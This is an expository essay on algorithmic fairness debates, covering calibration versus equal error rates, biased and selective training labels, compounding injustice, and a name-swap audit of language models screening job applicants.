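Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his example, a teacher grades 30 papers from each of two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 20% of the Bs in each section are mistakes (2 and 4 papers). So 10% of the students who deserved an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

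Filbert, one of the four in section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him in the same way there. From this Long builds what he calls the "no preference" argument:

1. A higher false positive rate does not give members of a group a reason to wish they had belonged to another group.
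2. Without such a reason, they have no complaint of procedural unfairness based on that rate.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference in rates is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Long strengthens the example by supposing that the teacher grades section 1 slightly more harshly, giving 12 Bs, 3 of them by mistake. The share of A students who get a B is now 15% in section 1 and still 40% in section 2. But Filbert should prefer section 2, where a B is less likely to be a mistake.

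Lippert-Rasmussen uses the same argument against calibration. An unqualified man might complain that he had less chance than a woman of benefiting from a mistake, because 48 of the 66 women the committee accepted were unqualified, compared with only 32 of the 194 men. But his chance of acceptance was 10%, the same as an unqualified woman's. He therefore has no reason to wish he had been a woman, and by Long's reasoning the unequal predictive values do not make the procedure unfair.

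Long's argument compares people who get the same grade or score, whereas Lippert-Rasmussen's compares people with the same qualifications. If we apply Lippert-Rasmussen's comparison to COMPAS, a Black defendant who will not reoffend does seem to have a reason to prefer being in the other group, since the false positive rate is 44.9% in his own group and 23.5% in the other. A qualified woman also has a reason to care about predictive value, because another employer who knew the committee's record would give less weight to its approval of her than to its approval of a man.

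Long could avoid this by changing only the defendant's race and keeping the rest of his record the same, since COMPAS would then give the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that comparison for questions about procedure but leaves wider questions of social justice open. But any procedure that ignores race passes this test, including the one used by the bank in the previous section, which lent by postcode to avoid Black applicants. Long would object to that bank on other grounds, since he allows that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate or if someone chose it to harm a group. The two "no preference" arguments therefore show, at most, that neither kind of inequality alone proves a procedure unfair.

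### The case for calibration

Long argues that a court that trusts a miscalibrated score in effect sets a lower threshold for one group, as a Florida court would for women if it took their COMPAS scores at face value. In his example, 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 would reoffend but only 60% of Black defendants would, so if a court detains everyone at that score, the Black defendants are twice as likely to be detained needlessly. Long accepts that different thresholds can be fair if mistakes do more harm in one group, but a difference in base rates does not justify them.

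Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration by ruling out the other criteria. He describes a plainly fair predictor and checks which criteria it violates. In his example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

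| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

The predictor treats no one unfairly because of their room, yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, all except calibration. This happens even though the base rates are equal, because more of the coins in room B have close to even odds of landing heads (the infra-marginality problem again). Hedden adds that the same uncalibrated score would be evidence of different risks for people in different groups, which he thinks amounts to treating people differently because of their group.

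Unlike the rooms in this example, race affects people's lives and opportunities. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden, which holds that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Hedden agrees that his example is unrealistic, but says that one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require that criterion.

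That is a good answer, but the same method threatens calibration. If Lippert-Rasmussen's committee is fair, it is a counterexample to calibration, just as the coins are to the other criteria. Lippert-Rasmussen also disputes Hedden's account of miscalibration, since the committee is miscalibrated precisely because it does not treat people differently by sex.

A score can also be calibrated for some groups and not for others. A score of 8 might mean the same risk for Black and white defendants but different risks for younger and older ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Lily Hu that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics of calibration.

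### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker condition called base-rate tracking. The difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates (Eva 2024, *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*). The idea is that a predictor should treat groups differently only to the extent that they really differ.

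When the decision is yes or no, the average score is the share of people accepted. The hiring committee accepts 38.8% of men and 13.2% of women, a gap of 25.6 percentage points, although the shares who are qualified differ by 32 points. The committee fails Eva's test because it treats men and women as more alike than they are. ProPublica's version of COMPAS fails in the opposite direction, by exaggerating the difference in rearrest rates. About 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had scores of 5 or more, a gap of 24 points, which is twice the gap in rearrest rates. This comparison depends on the cutoff, so it is only a rough guide to the scores themselves.

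Replacing calibration with base-rate tracking does not remove the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both when base rates differ. For yes-or-no verdicts the reason is simple. The share of a group that a predictor accepts is

FPR + *p*(1 − FPR − FNR)

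If two groups have equal error rates, the gap between their acceptance rates is the gap between their base rates multiplied by (1 − FPR − FNR). For the committee, this is 32 × 0.8, or 25.6 points. The acceptance gap would equal the 32-point gap in base rates only if the committee made no mistakes. Some compromise may still be possible, since Nielsen and Stewart (2024) describe another weakened form of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*.

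It is also doubtful that fairness always requires treating people according to their risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags go through the scanner even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something dangerous. Many people consider this fair because it ignores differences in risk.

### When sex carries information

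Some people reply to the hiring case that audits assume sex carries no information about qualifications. Here it does, because among the applicants the committee accepts, men are three times as likely as women to be qualified. On this view, an employer who ignores sex ignores relevant evidence, and passing the audit does not show that the employer's procedure is fair.

Lippert-Rasmussen answers that we can suppose the committee doesn't know that the base rates differ, and that its procedure would still seem unbiased. That ignorance would make the committee harder to blame. But the court in Long's example doesn't know that its scores are miscalibrated either, and Long still calls its procedure unfair. A real employer would also learn that the base rates differ once it saw how its hires performed.

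In another version of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and each in room B has a 30% chance. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. If fairness seems to require both calibration and ignoring group membership, Hedden would drop the second requirement.

Suppose the hiring committee forms only a favorable or an unfavorable impression of each applicant, and wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally harmful. A woman who makes a favorable impression has a 27% chance of being qualified, less than the 50% needed for acceptance. The most accurate policy would therefore be to reject every woman. This would reduce the number of mistakes about women from 50 to 20, but the committee would reject all 20 qualified women because other women lacked experience.

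A committee that distinguished between strong and weak impressions could still accept the most impressive women. Better information would help more. For example, if the committee were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the predictive value would be 98% for men and 80% for women, a gap of 18 points instead of 56. The women in the example are mostly unqualified because they lack experience, which an employer can check. Whether to use or ignore sex matters much less when the employer or model developer can measure qualifications directly.

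Castro, in *Just Machines*, argues that neither equal false positive rates nor calibration is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because such measures capture only whether someone applies rules impartially. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, also allows that perhaps neither measure defines fairness, but he still regards miscalibration as possible evidence of bias when different base rates do not explain it. Treating them as possible evidence of bias seems the most defensible use of either measure. If men and women were equally qualified on average, but the committee's approval was much better evidence of qualification for men, that would be a good reason to investigate the committee, just as it would be for a model.

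### One mistake at many employers

The hiring case involves a single decision maker, but many institutions can use the same software. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss this situation in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. Suppose all the borrowers named Jamila in a lender's training data happened to default. A model might learn to reject anyone with that name, even if the pattern was due to chance. Creel and Hellman think such an arbitrary mistake is not a moral problem in itself but becomes one if every lender uses the model, because a reliable borrower named Jamila then can't get a loan anywhere. This can happen even if lenders buy different models, so long as the developers trained them on the same flawed data.

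Suppose five employers each reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about one qualified applicant in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same model and give it the same information, that rises to one in ten. Each employer's false negative rate is 10% in both cases. It is also 10% for both men and women if the model's mistakes are spread as evenly between them as those of Lippert-Rasmussen's committee.

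Human employers' mistakes are also correlated, because recruiters read the same CVs and may share the same prejudices. But the racial gaps that Kline and colleagues measured varied widely between firms, so an applicant who faced discrimination at one firm often had a better chance at another. If those firms all adopted one model, the average gap might shrink, but the people the model wrongly rejected might be rejected by every firm.

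In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Thomsen rejects the view that an algorithm is morally bad only if it discriminates more than the human alternative. He also rejects the view that any wrongful discrimination makes it bad, and argues that the reasons against using it depend on a more complex comparison. For a model that would replace recruiters, the comparison should include repeated mistakes about the same applicants, since a model can match each recruiter's error rates and still leave more people with no job at all.

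Creel and Hellman's argument does not, however, require a stricter principle for algorithms than for people. A licensing board of human examiners can also exclude someone from a whole profession with one mistake. In both cases, each wrongful rejection does more harm because the person has no alternative. The principle that a threshold should reflect the harm of each kind of mistake therefore supports a lower threshold for both. For example, if a wrongful rejection becomes four times as harmful as a wrongful acceptance, the threshold should fall from 50% to 20%.

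Repeated mistakes make it more urgent to correct a widely used model, and they require an additional measurement, but they do not justify a separate standard of fairness for algorithms. No lender could discover these repeated mistakes by calculating its own error rates, so a regulator would have to follow the same applicants from one lender to the next. Lowering the threshold won't help Jamila if the model gives her a very low score. She needs a lender that uses different data, or a person with the authority to overrule the model.

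## How does the origin of the training data change what a disparity means?

The model that rejected people named Jamila had learned a coincidence from its training data. Training data also contain patterns that come from human decisions, such as whom a manager hired or whom a police officer searched. A model learns to predict a recorded answer, called the label, and developers usually test it against more labels from the same source. If earlier decisions distorted the labels, the test has the same distortion as the model. A measured disparity may then be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

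### Labels that record past decisions

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) cites several papers reporting that developers commonly train hiring software to predict whom human recruiters would choose. Such a model can do well in tests by copying the recruiters' prejudices.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. The manager accepts all the qualified men but only 30 of the qualified women. He rejects every woman who has taken a career break, although he wouldn't reject a man for taking one. None of the men in the records has taken a break, so a model can reproduce all his decisions by using career breaks, without knowing anyone's sex.

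| | Model that copies the manager | Model that accepts all qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Women accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Mistakes, judged by the manager's decisions | 0 | 20 |
| Mistakes, judged by applicants' qualifications | 20 | 0 |

If the company tests both models against the manager's decisions, the copy has no errors for either sex. The better model appears to favor women, because it accepts 20 of the 70 women the manager rejected and none of the men he rejected. Its apparent false positive rate is 29% for women and zero for men. The copy selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, but it would select the same percentages if only 30 of the women had been qualified. To find out how many were qualified, the company needs evidence that doesn't come from the manager, such as a test of the applicants' work.

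A correspondence audit could detect this manager's discrimination. If a researcher sent him a good CV with a career break under a man's name and a woman's name, he would accept the man and reject the woman. The model would reject both, because his direct discrimination has become a rule about career breaks, and a test that changes only the name can't detect that rule. The manager is to blame for his decisions, but the company chose to treat them as the definition of a good applicant, and it is responsible for what the model does with them.

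Rambachan and Roth mention work by the economist Bo Cowgill showing that an algorithm trained on human decisions can improve on them if those decisions are noisy enough. A model that learns from many managers averages out whatever varies at random between them, but it keeps any prejudice they share.

Some economists think developers should use biased labels anyway. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues consider an employer whose only measure of past employees' productivity is their performance reviews, which managers may have skewed against one group. They argue that an employer who wants a fair result should still train the most accurate model it can on these reviews and then set a lower threshold for that group. Suppose managers take half a point off every woman's rating. The women are still ranked correctly relative to one another,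 so the employer can correct the bias by lowering their threshold by half a point.

This is a good argument against throwing biased data away. But the employer has to know roughly how large the bias is, and can't learn that from the reviews alone. If managers mark down mothers more than other women, the ranking among women is also wrong, and no single threshold for women will correct it. An employer that sets separate thresholds for men and women may also break the law against disparate treatment.

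### Health costs in place of health

A label can be accurate and still be the wrong thing to predict. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one with the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program of extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

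The algorithm did not use race. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

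The hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and that some Black patients trust the health system less or get worse treatment from it. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when researchers assigned them to a Black doctor.

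A tester who changed a patient's recorded race would find no effect on the score, and one who checked calibration against costs would find little wrong. The tester would find the problem only by comparing the scores with patients' health, which the developer had not built the algorithm to predict. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) proposes that a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups. The hospital's algorithm nearly meets that standard for costs but fails it for health, so someone must decide what the algorithm is for before the standard can be used to judge whether it discriminates.

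Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on patients by simulation. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. Among the patients the hospital automatically identified, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a real algorithm has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores in each.

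| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, even though any of these labels might have seemed reasonable to a developer and each model predicted all three outcomes fairly well.

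Doctors had the final say on who entered the program, and they did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

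The developer did not cause the difference in spending, but it chose to predict spending, and the hospital chose to treat the prediction as a measure of need. The developer could also change the label. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with costs cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

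This remedy was available because the hospital had records of its patients' health. Courts have no comparable record of crime. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 24% and 15%. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the first group as 1.6 times as risky, and every test against arrest records would confirm the difference. The rearrest figures used by both sides in the dispute over COMPAS may be distorted in the same way. The distortion here comes mainly from the police, but a court is responsible if it treats predicted rearrest as predicted crime.

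### Outcomes only for people whom officers searched

Selective labels can also cause errors in a model, even if every recorded outcome is accurate and measures the right thing. Police records, for example, contain no outcomes for people whom officers did not search.

Suppose officers notice a cue, such as nervous behavior, that they don't write down. Half the people in each racial group show the cue. Of those who do, 30% are carrying contraband, as are 10% of the rest, so 20% of each group carries contraband. The officers are prejudiced and search every Black person, but they search white people only if they show the cue. A developer who knows each person's race, but not who showed the cue, could train a model on these records in at least three ways.

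| What the model predicts | White people | Black people | Black people, if officers had treated everyone alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Contraband, counting everyone else as carrying nothing | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Whether officers would search the person | 50% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, the only white people in the training data are those with the cue, so the model overestimates the risk for white people in general. The data include all the Black people, and the model estimates their risk correctly. In the second row, the developer has recorded every white person without the cue as innocent, although 10% of them were carrying something, so the model underestimates the risk for white people.

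If the police then searched everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%, the first model would select every white person and no Black people. With a threshold of 18%, the second model would select every Black person and no white people. Attribute flipping would show direct discrimination in both models, in opposite directions, although the two groups carry contraband equally often and the same prejudiced officers produced the data.

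In the first row, the officers' hit rates were 30% for white people and 20% for Black people, so Becker's outcome test correctly indicates that they searched Black people on weaker evidence. The model uses these same hit rates as its estimates of each group's risk, so evidence that the police had been too harsh on Black people leads to fewer searches of them. The model would pass a calibration check if the developer used only people whom officers had searched.

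Rambachan and Roth call this effect bias reversal. They prove that it occurs under three conditions:

- The labels are selective, as in the police records.
- The decision maker is prejudiced in Becker's sense and so applies a different threshold to one group.
- The decision maker uses information about people's risk that is missing from the training data.

The argument also depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate, which they would not be if officers planted evidence on Black people or ignored it on white people. It further depends on the developer training the model only on people with known outcomes, not correcting for how officers selected them, and having the model use race.

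The proof splits each person's risk into two parts. Let *μ* be the average risk of people who look the same in the data, and let *u* be the amount by which the unrecorded information raises or lowers one person's risk. Officers search when *μ* + *u* reaches their threshold *t*. The average risk among the people they search is then

*μ* + (the average of *u* among people for whom *u* is at least *t* − *μ*)

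If officers lower *t* for one group, they add people with smaller values of *u*, so this average can only fall or stay the same. In the example, *μ* is 20%, and *u* is +10 percentage points with the cue and −10 without it. For white people, the average is 20 + 10, or 30%. For Black people, the two values of *u* average to zero, so the average is 20%.

The third condition matters because a model that had the cue would learn that people with it have a 30% risk whatever their race. The model would have no outcomes for white people without the cue.

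The result compares a model trained on prejudiced decisions with the same model trained on unprejudiced ones. It does not show that either model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on that. They say that if a model trained on prejudiced searches is unfair to Black people, one trained on unprejudiced searches would be even more unfair. The effect can also harm a group that a decision maker tried to help. If a bank deliberately accepts riskier borrowers from a disadvantaged group, more of the group's borrowers will default, and a model that learns from those loans may treat the whole group as riskier than it is.

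For the other two rows of the table, Rambachan and Roth prove the opposite, which they call bias inheritance. The more prejudiced the officers are, the higher the risk the model predicts for Black people. Developers use both kinds of label. The second row's kind is common in some medical applications, where a developer might count untested patients as healthy. Using the third row's kind is the same approach as training a hiring model on managers' choices.

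Rambachan and Roth tested this on realistic data, using records of more than 350,000 searches from New York City's stop-and-frisk program between 2008 and 2013. For stops that led to a search, they estimated the chance of finding contraband from the person's characteristics, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then created artificial datasets by deleting the results of half the searches, as if those searches had never happened. They varied how prejudiced the simulated officers were across the datasets, so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of the remaining searches. Finally, they trained new models without the officers' stated reasons.

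As the prejudice increased, the model that learned only from the remaining searches put fewer Black people in the riskier half. The models that predicted the search itself, or counted the deleted searches as finding nothing, put more Black people in that half. This supports the theory on data with real characteristics and outcomes, but the prejudice was artificial and took exactly the form the theory assumes. The experiment does not show whether a model trained on the actual decisions of New York's police would put too many or too few Black people in the riskier half.

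Bias reversal can also occur when prejudice leaves fewer recorded outcomes for a group. Suppose half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants for a job impress the manager at an interview. In both groups, 80% of those who impress him would do the job well, compared with 40% of the rest. The manager hires every white applicant but only the Black applicants who impress him. A model trained on employees' performance would predict that 60% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants would do well. A model trained on the manager's choices would instead predict a 100% chance of being hired for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. So a hiring model can favor Black applicants because the manager who chose the employees in its training data was prejudiced against them.

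Removing race from the data makes the direction of the disparity harder to predict. In the search example, a model with no information about people would assign everyone the same risk. If the groups were the same size, that risk would be 23%, because officers found contraband in 35 of every 150 searches. If other features identified race perfectly, the model would make the same predictions as one that used race. Rambachan and Roth show that the gap can move either way between these extremes. They conclude that letting an algorithm use race may sometimes reduce discrimination.

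### Estimating the missing outcomes

Developers can sometimes correct for missing outcomes if cases are randomly assigned to decision makers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) do this in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, using bail cases from New York City, which assigns them to judges almost at random. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can commit misconduct, such as missing a court date.

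Random assignment helps because each judge sees similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 10% of those 60 commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases the same kinds of people plus 20 more, and 12% of those 80 commit misconduct. The number who commit misconduct rises from 6 to 9.6, so the extra 20 people account for 3.6, a rate of 18%. Researchers can therefore see outcomes for people whom the strict judge would have detained. With enough judges, they can estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone.

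Arnold and colleagues say that an algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. For example, among defendants who would cause no trouble, Black defendants might have more past arrests than white defendants. They measured these differences and removed them from the inputs. The resulting algorithms eliminated discrimination in this sense, and also predicted misconduct more accurately because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

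This result is important because developers often assume that a fairer model must be less accurate. The definition is still open to dispute, because it requires equal treatment of people who would go on to behave in the same way, which usually conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. The method also needs something close to random assignment, and police officers aren't randomly assigned to drivers. An employer that has never hired anyone without a degree also has no lenient manager whose hires could show how such applicants perform.

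If nobody can estimate the missing outcomes, the developer must still decide how to handle them. In the search example, the officers are responsible for the prejudice, but the developer's treatment of people the officers did not search determined which group the model harmed. A reviewer needs to know how the developer handled those people before interpreting the direction of a disparity.

### Too few examples of a group

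A model can also do badly for a group because its training data contains few examples from that group, even if the labels reflect no prejudice. For example, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) tested a popular program for identifying the language of a text on Twitter messages in the United States. The program classified 13.2% of messages associated with Black speakers as not being in English, compared with 7.6% of those associated with white speakers. The researchers did not know the writers' race, so they associated messages with each group using a statistical model that linked words to the racial makeup of the neighborhoods where people used them.

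In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) repeated the test with four programs and 20,000 messages. They compared messages of similar length because short messages are harder to identify and the groups' messages differed in length.

| Program | Correct for messages of up to 5 words, Black-associated | Correct for messages of up to 5 words, white-associated | Gap in percentage points, up to 5 words | Gap in percentage points, over 15 words |
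|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 19.7 | −3.0 |

The gaps were mostly small for long messages, but 42% of the Black-associated messages in the full collection had five words or fewer. Among messages that short, a company that used Twitter's labels to collect opinions in English would undercount Black speakers' opinions by 27% relative to white speakers' opinions.

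This disparity is easier to interpret than the one in COMPAS. Nearly all the messages were in English, so different base rates can't explain the gap in errors. There is also little doubt about the correct answer. Blodgett and O'Connor think the likely cause is that developers train such programs mainly on standard English. They did not test this by retraining the programs, but the language model from the 2016 study recognized some of the dialect messages correctly.

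The evidence about face recognition is less clear. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, and the gap in error rates between groups reached 34 percentage points. Many people attributed this to training data that contained mostly light-skinned faces.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues investigated why IBM's program correctly classified the gender of 98.5% of the light-skinned women in their photographs but only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women. They lightened the skin in the photographs of 212 dark-skinned women and changed nothing else. This corrected the program's answer for only five or nine of the women, depending on the method. Darkening the skin of 296 light-skinned women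 produced at most two new mistakes.

Hair length doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. The gap remained when Muthukumar and colleagues used other classifiers on images cropped to show only the face. Their further analysis suggested that the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered, as did makeup, which made the classifier they examined more likely to label a face female.

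Changing the skin color in a photograph is a form of attribute flipping. IBM's program nearly passed that test, yet it misclassified dark-skinned women almost 12 times as often as light-skinned women. The near-pass is strong evidence that skin color alone did not cause the disparity. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that the training data included too few dark-skinned women, because Muthukumar and colleagues did not change how many it included. A program that had seen few African women might have learned too little about how their faces vary.

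*Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), a Pew Research Center study, gives more direct evidence that equal numbers do not guarantee equal accuracy. Pew trained several models on equal numbers of men and women, and every one was still at least slightly more accurate for one sex. One group may vary more than the other, or the photographs may leave out what distinguishes its members. A developer can test whether a group's higher error rate comes from having too few examples by adding examples of that group in stages. If the error rate keeps falling, it is worth collecting more data. If it levels off above the other group's, something other than a shortage of examples is causing the remaining gap.

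A developer is more responsible for scarce data than for prejudiced labels, because it chose to train on the faces or messages that were easiest to collect and can test the model on each group before selling it. But past discrimination can also make data scarce. If banks refused to lend to a group for decades, no lender can collect records of the loans the banks would otherwise have made.

### When the data are accurate

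Better data could in principle fix all the problems described so far. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, points out that injustice can also affect data without making them inaccurate. A prejudiced manager's review misstates how well a woman works, but if discrimination has kept her salary low, the record of that salary is still correct. Data like the salary record can pass every test in this section and still disadvantage people because of an earlier wrong.

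Hellman argues that using such data can compound the injustice. On her account, someone compounds an injustice by taking the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for an action that makes the victim's situation worse. In one of her examples, Amy's partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the next year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will compound the injustice by charging Amy more because of the abuse. In another, Aliyah lacks the skills employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school, and an employer compounds that injustice when it rejects her for her poor skills.

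Hellman thinks this is a reason against the action, but other reasons can outweigh it. An employer may need someone with better skills than Aliyah's, and the principle might help only applicants who fall slightly short. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough that insurers should not charge more. But an insurer that acted alone might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so she suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers, and many US states have passed one.

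The idea is older than machine learning. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman traces it to a 1969 case in which a US appeals court stopped a company from using a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. She argues that the scale has changed since then. She imagines a lender that stops using income because discrimination has reduced Black applicants' pay, and lets a machine-learning system choose other predictors. The system picks credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination at work may have affected all three, so the lender could compound the same injustice without realizing it.

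In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the intuitions in such cases are better explained by a simpler duty not to cause further harm to people who are already unjustly badly off. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* he adds that algorithms such as COMPAS would rarely violate some versions of Hellman's duty. That seems right if the duty covers only decisions based on whether someone is a victim of injustice, because few models record this. Partly for this reason, Hellman also includes the immediate effects of injustice, but it is not obvious which effects count as immediate.

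The two views differ on a variation of Amy's case. Suppose Amy also goes skydiving, and the insurer charges her more for that. The extra charge has nothing to do with the abuse, so it does not compound that injustice. But it does harm someone who is already unjustly badly off, so Lippert-Rasmussen's simpler duty counts against it, just as it does against the charge for abuse. Many people would see a difference between the two charges, which supports Hellman. Lippert-Rasmussen allows that a second duty, not to implicate ourselves in injustice, may also play a part. That could explain the difference, but it brings his position close to hers.

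The disagreement affects what a developer would have to check. On Hellman's view, it is which inputs result from injustice, while on Lippert-Rasmussen's, it is which of the people harmed by the decision are already unjustly badly off, whatever the inputs are. A bank could satisfy Hellman's view by removing the inputs that result from injustice and still violate Lippert-Rasmussen's.

In a summary for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson doubts that compounding a past injustice wrongs the individual. He argues that the central problem may be that accurate predictions entrench unjust patterns, an argument he developed in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021). On this view, one loan officer who relies on income does little harm, but a model that decides most of a country's loans could keep a whole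 group poor, even if it treats each applicant just as the officer would.

None of these views implies that using accurate data about the effects of injustice is always wrong. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced costs with a measure of illness, more Black patients qualified for help, and some of them were ill partly because of past injustice. The same medical records would count against those patients if a life insurer used them.

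*Algorithmic fairness: challenges to building an effective regulatory regime* argues that it may be unfair to make developers alone correct disparities that come from a long history of racial oppression. We don't expect human decision makers to undo past injustice at every opportunity, and collective political action is likely to work better. This is a reasonable limit on a bank's responsibility when its data are accurate. But a company that predicts costs when it needs to know who is ill doesn't have this excuse, because it can correct its own mistake by changing the label its model is trained to predict.

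## What do name-change audits of language models show?

Unlike a conventional scoring model, a language model reads the whole application, including the applicant's name. It is trained on huge amounts of text and responds to written instructions, so researchers can copy audits of employers almost exactly. They tell the model to act as a recruiter, show it a CV and record its answer.

### 24,024 pairs of applicants

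Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modeled their audit in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. They collected 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview.

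They tested 14 models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only pairs in which one applicant got a yes and the other a no affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the white applicant got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means that the model favored white-sounding names.

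| Model | Release | Share of applicants who got a yes | Gap in percentage points | Pairs where only the white applicant got a yes | Pairs where only the Black applicant got a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
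| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that favored white-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names by a statistically significant margin (seven after correction for the number of models tested), and the other four had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

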